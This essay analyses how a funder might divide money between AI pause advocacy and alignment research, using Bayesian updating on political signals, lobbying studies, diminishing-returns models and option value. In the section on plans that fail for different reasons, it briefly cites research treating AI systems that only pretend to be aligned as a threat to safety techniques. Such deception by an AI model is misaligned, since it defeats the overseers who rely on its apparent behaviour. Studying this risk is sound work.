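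When q is near the break-even point, the fund can also pay for better evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar choice for doctors, who withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat when it is above a higher one, and order a test when it is in between. Suppose the fund could commission confidential interviews with Republican congressional offices, and the results would be encouraging 70% of the time in the responsive state and 20% of the time otherwise. The interviews could change the decision only if q started between about 7% and 40%. If q started at 60%, even a discouraging result would leave it at 36%, and the fund would stay.

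After four quiet quarters, q is at about 22%. A discouraging result from the interviews would cut it to 9% and keep the fund from wasting its next $10m. The chance to make that correction is worth as much as $3.7m of extra alignment work, far more than the interviews would probably cost.

### Counting the same evidence once

The calculation goes wrong if the staff treat several readings with one cause as separate evidence. Suppose they track hearings, bills and speeches, and all three are absent because Congress is in recess. If they apply the 0.89 ratio three times each quarter, q falls below 20% in the second quarter instead of the fifth. After four quarters it is 10%, less than half the correct figure.

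Good news can mislead them in the same way. The Hugging Face breach led to Sam Altman's remarks, the employees' letter, Dario Amodei's call for slower progress and heavy press coverage. If the staff counted these as four independent signs of progress, each tripling the odds, q would jump from 30% to 97%. Counting them as one sign would raise q to 56%. The right answer is probably a little above 56%, because the people who signed the letter added some judgment of their own.

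In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) showed experimentally that many people make this mistake and that their beliefs swing too far as a result. They scored each participant's answers so that 0 meant allowing fully for the overlap between signals and 1 meant ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping signals and 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. Higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, made almost no difference. When they simplified the task, the median fell to zero, although individual scores still varied widely. A fund's staff may therefore do better with a handful of indicators than with thirty, even if they care a lot about getting the answer right.

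To avoid double-counting, the staff can estimate how likely each new reading was given the readings they have already counted. Suppose the employees' letter was 80% likely in the responsive state and 60% likely otherwise, given the breach and the first reactions. The letter then multiplies the odds by 1.33 instead of 3, and q rises from 56% to 63%.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The illustrative fund has a 44% chance of seeing five quiet quarters in a row in the responsive state, and a 77% chance in the unresponsive state. A fund that leaves after five quiet quarters would therefore abandon nearly half of the campaigns it should have continued.

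The theory of punctuated equilibrium, developed by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, gives some reason to expect long periods without visible progress. It holds that policy stays nearly fixed for years and then changes abruptly, because lawmakers can attend to only a few problems at once and many people can block a bill. Pressure may build for a long time without any effect until it is strong enough to overcome these obstacles.

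Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, tested this idea on 15 data sets with a total of 305,486 observations. The data covered congressional hearings, news coverage, laws, presidential orders, budgets, elections and, for comparison, the stock market. The researchers measured how far the changes in each set departed from a bell curve, and in all 15 they found more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have. The pattern was stronger in institutions where decisions were harder to reach.

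Their main example is the US Social Security pension. Congress amended the programme in 1939 and made only two very minor adjustments over the next decade. During that time, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Then in 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people. A fund that judged the campaign by new laws would have had almost nothing to report for ten years, while one that counted bills would have seen the number fall to 17 in 1943.

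A period without activity is therefore stronger evidence at some stages of the process than at others. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, friction increases as a proposal moves from discussion towards a final decision. A year without hearings should thus lower q more than a year without a law. Suppose the probability of a quarter without a law is 99% in the responsive state and 99.9% otherwise. If laws were the fund's only indicator and none passed, q would take about 15 years to fall from 30% to the break-even.

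The pattern may be weakening in the United States. *The Decline of Incrementalism in U.S. Lawmaking* (2024), a study of public laws from 1949 to 2022, reports fewer small changes since 1995 and more moderate and very large ones. It attributes the shift mainly to partisan conflict in congressional committees. Advocates might now see a moderate AI law before a drastic one, so the fund could infer slightly more from seeing neither than it could have in the 1940s.

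The responsive state can also begin or end while the fund is watching, for example after an election or an accident. Suppose the state has a 2% chance of switching each quarter, in either direction. The fund's estimate for the coming quarter then takes 12 quiet quarters to fall below the break-even, instead of five, because the political situation may have changed since the earlier quiet quarters, which makes them weaker evidence.

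A period without results may still be informative, and a burst of policy change may never come. Jones and colleagues compare policy changes to earthquakes, whose overall pattern scientists know but whose dates they can't predict. Advocates for any failing campaign could say that the pressure is still building, so the fund needs to know how often campaigns that have achieved nothing so far succeed later.

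### What happened to 98 lobbying campaigns

The best evidence on this comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They chose lobbying organisations at random from official disclosure reports, giving busier ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently, which picked up obscure issues as well as famous ones. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, and followed each issue for about four years.

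| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years. Of the 68 issues with no change by then, ten (15%) changed in the next two years, all significantly. After two years without change, the chance of change over the next two was therefore roughly half what it had been at the start. In the illustrative calculation, eight quiet quarters also halve q, from 30% to 15%. The two figures measure different things, and lobbyists had already been working on most of the issues for years, but the match suggests that the fund's guesses are not wildly wrong.

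Most of the obvious predictors of success were weak. The correlation between a side's resources and its success was only 0.08, partly because well-funded campaigns tended to attract well-funded opponents. Attention to an issue from the media and government was also weakly correlated with success, at 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four. A large resource advantage over the other side did help campaigns for change at first, raising their estimated chance of at least modest success within two years from 17% to 32%. Baumgartner and colleagues detected no such effect after four years.

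The president's position mattered much more. A typical campaign for change had a 24% chance of some success within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively promoted change, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy.

The fund can calculate likelihood ratios from these counts instead of guessing them. White House support was 6.7 times as common among issues with significant change as among the rest, and White House opposition was about 0.28 times as common. If q is 30%, support would raise it to 74% and opposition would cut it to 11%, so one clear statement of opposition would count as much as 11 quiet quarters.

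The fund should use such large adjustments cautiously. They rest on small numbers of issues, and presidents may prefer to join campaigns that are already winning. The sample ranged from hearing tests for babies to trade with China, so it is a rough guide to an international ban on a new technology. A high chance of success also doesn't necessarily mean that more advocacy would help, since a president fully committed to a halt might not need it.

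### Single triggers, counts, indexes and decision trees

The simplest rule has a single trigger. For example, the fund might stop funding advocacy if the president promises to veto any halt. Everyone can see whether this has happened, so the staff have little room to argue. But a single reading can mislead, and the president can break the promise.

A rule that requires several bad readings, known as a k-of-n rule, gives some protection against error. Suppose the fund watches five indicators, each of which looks bad 40% of the time in a responsive state and 70% of the time in an unresponsive one. If the fund left whenever one chosen indicator looked bad, it would wrongly leave a responsive state 40% of the time and correctly leave an unresponsive one 70% of the time. If it waits until at least three of the five look bad, those rates become 32% and 84%. These gains assume that the indicators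 are independent. If all five always move together, they act as a single indicator, and the rates return to 40% and 70%.

Counting also gives a minor reading the same weight as a major one. A weighted index avoids this by adding up a score for each reading. If each score is the natural logarithm of the reading's likelihood ratio, the total produces the same q as the updating method above. A quiet quarter scores −0.11, visible progress +1.10, White House support +1.90 and White House opposition −1.27. If q starts at 30%, the fund leaves when the total falls below −0.54.

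An index works less well when a campaign has to meet several conditions at once. A worldwide halt couldn't last without inspection, but favourable polls and a dozen new co-sponsors could keep the total high even if China had refused every form of it. A decision tree deals with such cases by having the fund answer questions in order, where each answer determines the next question.

### The AI Futures Project's conditional plan

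Lifland describes a tree of this kind, which the AI Futures Project recommends to governments. The United States would first pause AI research and development, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States also tried to slow China down.

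The talks could aim for an agreement on either Plan S, the halt that MIRI's researchers drafted, or Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Plan A works, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

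A funder could attach a budget to each step, paying for domestic campaigns before a pause, for diplomats and verification researchers during the talks, and mostly for alignment if development resumes. The last condition usefully requires more than a failed negotiation to end the effort, because the two governments could try again.

But Lifland doesn't specify how long negotiators should try or what would show that China was determined to race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If he is right, what we can infer from a refusal depends on how equal the offer was. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese government determined to race would reject any offer 95% of the time, while a more flexible government would reject a lopsided offer 80% of the time and an equal offer 20% of the time.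 Then rejection of a lopsided offer multiplies the odds that China is determined to race by only 1.2, while rejection of an equal offer multiplies them by almost five. The fund should therefore not give up on talks until China has refused a reasonably equal offer.

A tree can also omit a possibility. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that limits on large data centres would not be enough if researchers published a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A includes significant measures to slow such research. Whoever is right, a funder would want to know in advance what to do if inspectors could no longer find the computers used to build such AI.

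The AI Futures Project has already changed the order of its own tree. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) said it might be better to start at home, partly because weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a 15% cap in a scheme to shift AI companies' computing power away from improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most rapid period of progress by a year, and they wanted governments to use that year to arrange something more durable.

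These revisions are a good model for changing a rule because the group stated the old order, the new one and its reasons for the change. But they also show that a detailed plan can need correction within a month, so a funder shouldn't expect to follow the same tree for five years.

### How threshold rules fail in use

People who commit to a rule may change it when they dislike its result. Dickens complains that AI companies have done this with their safety policies, removing a requirement when they fail to meet it. A fund's staff could do the same by deciding, after five quiet quarters, that six would be fairer. They could also do it in the other direction, by deciding after a long-awaited hearing that only a floor vote counts. The warning sign is a change that takes effect immediately and reverses the decision the fund was about to make.

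To prevent this, the fund can delay any amendment until the following review. It can also keep calculating the old rule's result, so that everyone can see how much difference the amendment made.

Choosing indicators after the fact is harder to spot, because each choice can look reasonable. Suppose the staff have 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance per quarter of showing progress in an unresponsive state. At least one will show progress in about 64% of quarters, giving staff who want to continue a reason to do so. Staff who want to leave will have even more indicators to choose from, since most will usually show no progress.

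The California legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and the governor vetoed it. Dickens treats the near-success as a sign that a win isn't far away. But the veto also shows opposition from the executive, which was one of the worst signs for a campaign in the 98-issue study. Either reading is defensible, and neither should affect the budget much unless the fund decided beforehand how to count a bill that was passed and then vetoed.

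Dickens also wrote before the 2026 midterms that there was "a good chance" Congress would be friendlier to regulation afterwards. The Democratic victories probably proved him right. Because he made the prediction beforehand, it is better evidence of his judgment than an explanation written after the vote. It would have been better still if he had given a probability for a testable outcome, such as a 70% chance that a committee would approve a named bill by June 2027.

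Dated forecasts like this let the fund learn whose judgment to trust. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one adviser gives visible progress a 15% chance next quarter and another gives it 5%. If there is no progress, they score 0.0225 and 0.0025. If there is, they score about 0.72 and 0.90. One quarter without progress barely separates their scores, so at each review the fund should ask for 20 or 30 forecasts on smaller matters, such as co-sponsors, the publication of inspection rules or the next meeting between American and Chinese experts.

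Forecasting is also a partial check on judges who have a stake in the answer. Advocates know most about their meetings with lawmakers, but their salaries may depend on q staying above 20%. Alignment researchers would gain if q fell below it. A grantmaker who has publicly backed one side for years has a reputation to protect. An estimate that never moves against the interests of the person making it, whatever the readings show, is a sign of bias. The fund should still ask all these people for information, but it shouldn't let any of them set the likelihood ratios alone.

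Outside reviewers can help most at the beginning. The fund could ask two people it doesn't fund to approve the definitions and ratios before the first quarter, and to check at each review that the staff have applied them. The reviewers could also test the rule on a few invented years of news. Lawfare's podcast introduction to *AI 2040* describes a similar technique, which the scenario's creators call "scenario scrutiny", of testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. The reviewers might find, for instance, that the rule would cut off advocacy money a month before a scheduled summit.

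Finding independent reviewers will be difficult in a field that depends heavily on one donor. Political scientists and former legislative staff who have never worked on AI might be the best candidates. They would know less about the technology, but q depends mainly on how governments behave. The fund should also ask where each reviewer gets their information, since two people who have read the same newsletter can agree without adding any evidence.

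## Splitting the budget or switching it

After five quiet quarters, the illustrative fund's estimate of q, the probability that the world is in the responsive state, falls just below the 20% threshold, so its next dollar should go to alignment. But whether the staff should take $2m out of the $30m advocacy budget or close the whole programme depends on how quickly the return to each kind of work changes as its budget grows or shrinks.

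### Diminishing returns

In most fields, funders pay for the best opportunities first. A small advocacy budget pays for meetings with the most receptive lawmakers, and a larger one also pays for repeat visits to the least receptive. When the fund moves money from advocacy to alignment, the remaining advocacy projects are better on average than the original set, while the new alignment projects are worse than the existing ones. The fund should stop moving money when the next dollar would do equal good in advocacy or alignment.

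Logarithmic returns are a simple version of this, in which each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. If w is the weight of one kind of work and x is its budget, its value is w·ln(x) and the next dollar adds w/x. The best split makes w/x equal for both kinds of work, so each gets a share of the money equal to its share of the total weight. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) derives the same rule for any number of kinds of work.

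The staff can fit the weights to the fund's earlier estimates. When q is 30%, $10m adds 0.072 points in advocacy, which has three lots of $10m, and 0.047 points in alignment, which has seven. If these are the rates of return at the present budgets, then

advocacy weight = 3 × 0.072 = 0.216

alignment weight = 7 × 0.047 = 0.329

best advocacy share = 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.329) ≈ 40%

The advocacy weight is proportional to q, so the best advocacy share falls to 30% when q is 20%, and to 18% when q is 10%. The fund already spends 30% on advocacy, which is why the break-even q was 20%. A fund that has just crossed its threshold should therefore move almost no money. After eight quiet quarters, when q is 15%, the best advocacy budget is still about $25m.

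Cutting advocacy too far can be worse than not cutting it at all. When q is 10%, reducing advocacy from $30m to $18m raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.015 points, but reducing it to $3m lowers that chance by 0.06 points, and any cut to below about $9m is worse than no cut. Small corrections matter much less. Moving $5m when q is 15% adds only 0.003 points, about as much as an extra $600,000 of alignment work would. If the move would cost more than $600,000 in redundancy payments and staff time, the fund should wait.

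This formula can never justify closing a programme, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *How to use our talents based on Information Theory* (2010) describes a "water-filling" rule for logarithmic returns, which avoids the problem when the first dollar spent on an activity has a finite return. Each dollar goes to the activity where it has the highest return, and an activity gets nothing if its first dollar would return less than the last dollar spent elsewhere. If volunteers and free press coverage provide the equivalent of $20m of advocacy whatever the fund does, the fund should stop paying for advocacy when q falls below about 5.5%.

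The steepness of the curve matters too. The table gives the best advocacy share under several illustrative assumptions.

| Assumed returns | q = 30% | q = 20% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Logarithmic, with $20m of free advocacy | 43% | 31% | 12% |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| Ten times the money does about three times the good | 50% | 31% | 10% |

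If returns hardly diminished, so that ten times the money did eight times the good, the best share would be 97% when q is 30% and almost nothing when q is 10%. A funder who wants to switch completely at a threshold in effect assumes that the last advocacy grant is nearly as good as the first.

### Why uncertainty alone is no reason to split

In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to the charity she thinks worthiest. He rejected a common reason for dividing donations, which is not knowing which approach will work. He imagined someone who plans to give to the aid organisation CARE and then to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger's gift to CARE wouldn't make her skip CARE, her own first gift shouldn't make her switch to the cancer charity.

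*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a small donor does the most good by giving to only one charity. A small gift barely changes the return on the next one, so the total effect of the donor's gifts is roughly the sum of each charity's return multiplied by the money it receives. That sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest return. Uncertainty affects the estimate of each return, but it doesn't give the donor a reason to choose a lower one.

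In the illustrative fund, the 0.072 points from advocacy already account for a 70% chance that the state is unresponsive and the money achieves nothing. If returns were constant, putting $5m into each side would add about 0.06 points, less than putting all $10m into advocacy. The fund should split its budget because the budget is large enough to change the returns. With logarithmic returns, even staff who were certain that the state was responsive would put only 69% of the budget into advocacy.

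### Risk aversion and worldviews

A donor who dislikes risk may still want to split her budget. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends a decision rule that lets donors give possible gains above the worst case less weight than their probability. Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good, with equal probability. She weights each unit above the worst case by the square of the probability of getting it. Giving everything to one charity then scores 2.5. Splitting the money equally scores the same if the charities always do equally well, 2.63 if their results are independent, and 3 if one does well exactly when the other does badly. Someone who maximises expected good would score every option at 3.

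Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. This dispute does not affect the illustrative fund's budget, because the fund's formula counts only two outcomes, good and bad. With only two outcomes, Buchak's score rises whenever the probability of the good one rises, so a cautious fund and a bold one prefer the same split. Risk aversion would matter to a fund that distinguished between degrees of success, or to a donor who wanted to be sure that her own money had made a difference.

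Ambiguity, however, where nobody can settle on a single probability, can justify a split. Suppose one adviser thinks $10m would add 0.12 points in advocacy and 0.02 in alignment, and another thinks it would add 0.02 and 0.08. A fund that judges each option by its worst case can count on only 0.02 points from either kind of work alone, but on 0.05 from an equal split. As Buchak shows, this works only if the estimates constrain each other. Splitting would offer no protection if advocacy and alignment could both turn out to be nearly useless. It also lowers the expected benefit here, since a fund that trusted both advisers equally would expect 0.07 points from advocacy and 0.06 from the split.

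Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, explained why Coefficient Giving, which he co-founded, funded several causes instead of only the one it thought best. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that chickens matter morally almost as much as people. He guessed that ten times as much money for a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. On that guess, if one worldview out of ten is five times as good as the others, putting the whole budget into it does ten units of good, while splitting the budget equally does 14.

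This calculation depends on diminishing returns, and Karnofsky says it holds only when the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. He also gives an argument that doesn't require comparing the worldviews. If people with different values bargained before they knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on everyone's causes. The rich person would give up about half of what she could achieve for her own cause, and the others would gain far more.

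Such a bargain suits a dispute over the value of animals better than one over AI strategy. Most pause advocates and alignment researchers want humanity to survive but disagree about what will work, so more evidence could in principle settle their disagreement. They also differ in some of their values, such as how bad they think it would be never to build superintelligence. A funder could reasonably give each side a minimum budget because of these differences, but they would be a small part of the case for splitting the budget.

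### Plans that fail for different reasons

Some people in AI safety want "breadth-first" plans, which combine several actions that depend on different conditions. A plan that needs eight independent conditions to hold, each of them 90% likely, has only a 43% chance of working. It is safer to have other plans that would still work if one of those conditions failed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this idea within alignment research. If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three cheap techniques that fit into companies' current training methods were vulnerable to the same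 five conditions, including sudden jumps in capability and AI systems that only pretend to be aligned.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were much less practical. One of them, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so a company racing its competitors would have a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai consider political action central to making developers willing and able to accept such drawbacks. If they are right, advocacy can remove an obstacle that further research might not. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment.

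Different weaknesses alone don't justify funding both advocacy and alignment research, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Suppose either could prevent disaster alone, and each $10m spent on one raises its chance of success by five percentage points. Spending $100m on one gives a 50% chance of preventing disaster, while splitting the money evenly gives only about 44% if their chances of success are independent. The split does worse because sometimes both succeed when one would have been enough.

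Now suppose that returns diminish, so the first $50m spent on a plan adds 35 percentage points to its chance of success and the second adds 15. Spending the whole budget on one plan still gives a 50% chance of success. Splitting it evenly gives a 58% chance that at least one plan succeeds if the plans are independent, 70% if they never succeed together, and only 35% if they always succeed or fail together. So correlation matters a great deal, but mainly when returns diminish.

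Advocacy and alignment probably fall between these cases. A hostile government could block a pause without affecting most research, and a technical dead end in alignment wouldn't stop a treaty. But both would fail if dangerous AI arrived before either had produced results. The fund's formula already counts alignment gains separately in worlds with and without a delay, so the staff should include any interaction between advocacy and alignment in those estimates. Adding a bonus for diversity afterwards would count that interaction twice.

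### If advocacy needs a critical mass

The case for trimming the budget fails if advocacy achieves little until it reaches a certain size. One lobbyist can arrange meetings, but winning a vote may take lawyers, local organisers and staff who can answer opponents the same day. Returns would then rise before they fall. *Quantifying optimal resource allocation strategies for controlling epidemics* (2023) modelled how to divide money between preventing infections and speeding recovery, and found that when both measures had constant or increasing returns, the best long-run policy was to put everything into one of them.

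In the following illustration, advocacy needs nearly $30m a year to be effective, and alignment still has logarithmic returns. The second column gives advocacy's effect on the chance of a good outcome if the state is responsive. The other columns give the expected gain or loss compared with spending the full $100m on alignment.

| Advocacy budget | Effect if responsive (points) | Net gain, q = 30% | Net gain, q = 20% | Net gain, q = 10% |
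|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10m | 0.05 | −0.020 | −0.025 | −0.030 |
| $20m | 0.20 | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| $30m | 0.80 | +0.123 | +0.043 | −0.037 |
| $40m | 1.04 | +0.144 | +0.040 | −0.064 |

When q is 10%, the logarithmic rule gives an advocacy budget of $18m. Here, spending about that much is worse than keeping the full $30m, and closing the programme is better than either. Ignoring the cost of rebuilding the organisations later, the fund should keep at least $30m in advocacy until q falls to about 15%, then withdraw all of it.

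A funder can rarely know where such a threshold lies. *The one charity theorem* notes that a project with a fixed funding target offers smooth expected returns to a small donor, because the donor doesn't know how much others will give. The illustrative fund's staff don't have to guess what other donors will give, but they could be just as unsure of the threshold. If they thought it equally likely to be anywhere between $10m and $40m, each extra dollar in that range would have the same chance of reaching it. The expected return on each extra dollar would then be constant across the range instead of rising, which still favours concentration.

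There is little evidence on whether advocacy needs a critical mass. ControlAI's single Canadian employee got meetings with 89 lawmakers, so at least the early stages don't seem to need a large budget. ControlAI's guesses about the chance of an international ban also imply strongly diminishing returns between $50m and $500m a year. There could still be a threshold for winning a contested vote. Alignment research may have thresholds too, for example if an experiment is useless below a certain amount of computing power.

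The fund could reasonably start with the logarithmic split and ask each large advocacy group for the smallest budget at which it could still do its main job. If a group's share would fall below that minimum, the fund should either pay the minimum or close the grant. As a result, the fund might support only one or two advocacy groups while still splitting its overall budget between advocacy and alignment research.

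### The field's split and one donor's

The best split for the whole field is usually a poor guide for one donor. Suppose a second donor joins the illustrative fund when q is 30% and the best advocacy share is 40%, but the fund still spends only 30% on advocacy. If she has $1m, she should give it all to advocacy, which would raise the field's advocacy share to only 30.7%. She should split her money only if she has more than about $17m. With $20m, she should give about $18m to advocacy and the rest to alignment.

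This makes Landsburg's advice compatible with a diverse field, as long as donors don't all follow the same recommendation at once. *Diversity In Giving* points out that if everyone gave to the best charity, it would soon have more money than it could use well. Buchak similarly concludes that if everyone else funds one approach, a risk-averse donor should give everything to the other, because that hedges the group's bet. Research apparently receives much more money than advocacy, so a small donor who thinks the two are similarly promising has good reason to fund only advocacy.

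The fund might respond to the second donor's gift by cutting its own advocacy spending and moving the savings to alignment. If it cut 50 cents for each dollar she gave, her money would in effect be divided equally between the two, and each $10m would add about 0.06 points instead of 0.072. If it cut a full dollar for each dollar she gave, her choice would not affect the split. She should therefore ask the fund what it plans to do, preferably before announcing her gift.

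New donors can also change the return on existing money. If someone added $70m to alignment in the illustrative case, the logarithmic rule would halve the gain from the next $10m of research. The break-even value of q would fall from 20% to about 10%, so the fund should keep paying for advocacy through many more quiet quarters.

A change on this scale is plausible. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the IPO price. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share of the new wealth, but even 1% of the pledge would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Pollard adds that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so funders have a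 few months to consider how they would respond.

### Money and people that can't move freely

American tax law limits how far a donor can follow any of these calculations. Charities that receive tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't deductible. This legal division doesn't match the one between research and advocacy, since Dickens lists MIRI and PauseAI US as charities and ControlAI as a 501(c)(4).

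Under the 2026 rules, a top-bracket donor with an income of $5m who gives $1m to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) aren't deductible, so for the same personal cost she could give one only $659,000, and it would have to do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. In the illustrative case, advocacy does 1.53 times as much good as alignment, so losing the deduction would wipe out nearly all of its advantage.

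Money already set aside for charity is even less flexible. Dickens keeps most of his in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and pays out grants later. The fund can't support political groups, so he budgets for political donations separately. Donors can easily move ordinary savings to research, but they can't withdraw money from a charitable account to pay for a political campaign. Anyone who might want to fund a campaign later should keep some money outside such accounts. Small donors also still have a role in political funding because the law limits individual contributions. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Dickens that its political action committee depends on small donors even though the organisation as a whole may be well funded.

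People are harder to move than money. Suppose the returns are those of the illustrative fund when q is 30%, and an alignment researcher is as productive as the average researcher on her salary. She should switch to advocacy only if she would be at least 65% as productive as an advocate the fund could hire for the same pay. A researcher who explains things well to lawmakers may easily meet that threshold, but one who dislikes meetings probably won't. Some people can learn advocacy fairly quickly, as ControlAI's employee in Canada did, but an advocate without technical training would probably need years to become a useful alignment researcher.

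The supply of grantmakers limits how fast money can move in either direction. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander recalls asking the grantmaker Julian Hazell why charities couldn't hire more bright young people. Hazell replied that they needed relatively senior people who focused on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. A fund that moved $12m into alignment in one quarter might have nobody free to judge the new proposals. It could move the money over a year instead, or give more to researchers it already knows.

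Paying for campaigns against AI companies can also make it harder to work with those companies. A company may hesitate to give outside testers access to its unreleased models if the testers' main donor also pays for a campaign to shut the company down. Running the testing and the campaign through separate organisations with their own boards would help, though the company could still find out who funds both. Before making a large advocacy grant, the fund should ask its researchers how much of their work depends on such access.

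Donors with shares in AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of Anthropic's planned giving depends on its share price. If a successful campaign for a halt cut that price by 10%, the founders' pledge would lose about $11bn, roughly six times Manifund's estimate for all the larger AI safety funders in 2026. Some of these donors may pay for such a campaign anyway, but a fund that supports pause advocacy shouldn't count on their money to replace its own.

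## The option value of continued advocacy

The budget splits so far assume that the illustrative fund can reverse a cut as easily as make one. That is roughly true for advertising. But if a cut closes an advocacy group, its staff find other jobs, and the fund can't simply rehire them a year later. A group's option value is the value of keeping it available until the fund knows more. That value can justify paying for advocacy that isn't currently the best use of the money.

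### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent, nobody yet knows how much people will value the land if it stays wild, and better information will come with time. The paper concludes that an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat.

Suppose the owner of a valley can develop it now for a profit of $110m, or in a year for $100m. If left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth $200m or nothing, and the owner will learn which from surveys within a year. If the owner had to choose today, developing would be better, because the wild valley is worth only $100m on average. But an owner who waits can keep the valley wild if it turns out to be valuable and develop it if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth $150m on average, $40m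 more than developing now.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures of this benefit. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning if the land stays wild, which is $50m here. The measure economists apply to investments is the net gain from waiting, which is $40m after subtracting the $10m cost of delay. A funder needs the net figure because an advocacy group costs money to maintain during the wait.

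The OECD gives three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. Advocacy at least partly meets all three. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the decision-maker chose. In politics, some information comes only through doing advocacy, since advocates who regularly meet lawmakers may notice a change of mood before newspapers report it. A fund that closed all its advocacy groups would find it harder to tell when to reopen them.

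### How one threshold becomes two

Suppose an advocacy group costs $5m a year and currently does as much good as $v million of alignment work. If opening and closing the group were free, the fund would keep it open whenever v was above 5. Suppose instead that closing it costs $2m in redundancy pay and broken leases, rebuilding it costs $20m, and the fund earns 10% a year on unspent money.

If v will never change again, the fund only has to account for the interest it loses by rebuilding or closing. Rebuilding uses $20m that would have earned $2m a year, so it makes sense only if v is above 7. Closing uses $2m that would have earned $0.2m a year, so it makes sense only if v is below 4.8. Between 4.8 and 7, the fund should keep an open group open and a closed one closed.

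Uncertainty moves the thresholds further apart. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the group's prospects will change sharply within a year. A fund considering closing the group can wait a year at a cost of $(5 − v)m. Waiting saves $0.2m in interest and, if prospects recover, the $2m cost of closing the group and the $20m cost of rebuilding it. The expected saving is $2.4m in total, so the fund should close the group only if v is below $2.6m.

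By the same reasoning, a fund should be slower to reopen a group. Waiting a year saves $2m in interest and has a one in ten chance of saving the fund from spending $22m to open a group and close it again. The fund should therefore reopen only if v is above 9.2.

These thresholds can be converted into values of q, the fund's estimate of the chance that more advocacy can still make a difference. The results below assume that the group's value is proportional to q and equals its cost when q is 20%.

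| Cost of rebuilding (illustrative) | Yearly chance of a sharp change | Exit threshold for q | Re-entry threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing are free | any | 20% | 20% |
| $20m | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| $20m | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| $20m | 20% | 2% | 46% |
| $40m | 10% | 2% | 53% |
| $2.5m | 10% | 17% | 23% |

With an exit threshold of 10%, a fund that starts with q at 30% would close the group after 12 quiet quarters instead of five. It would then take two quarters of visible progress to reopen the group, with the first raising q to about 25% and the second to about 50%.

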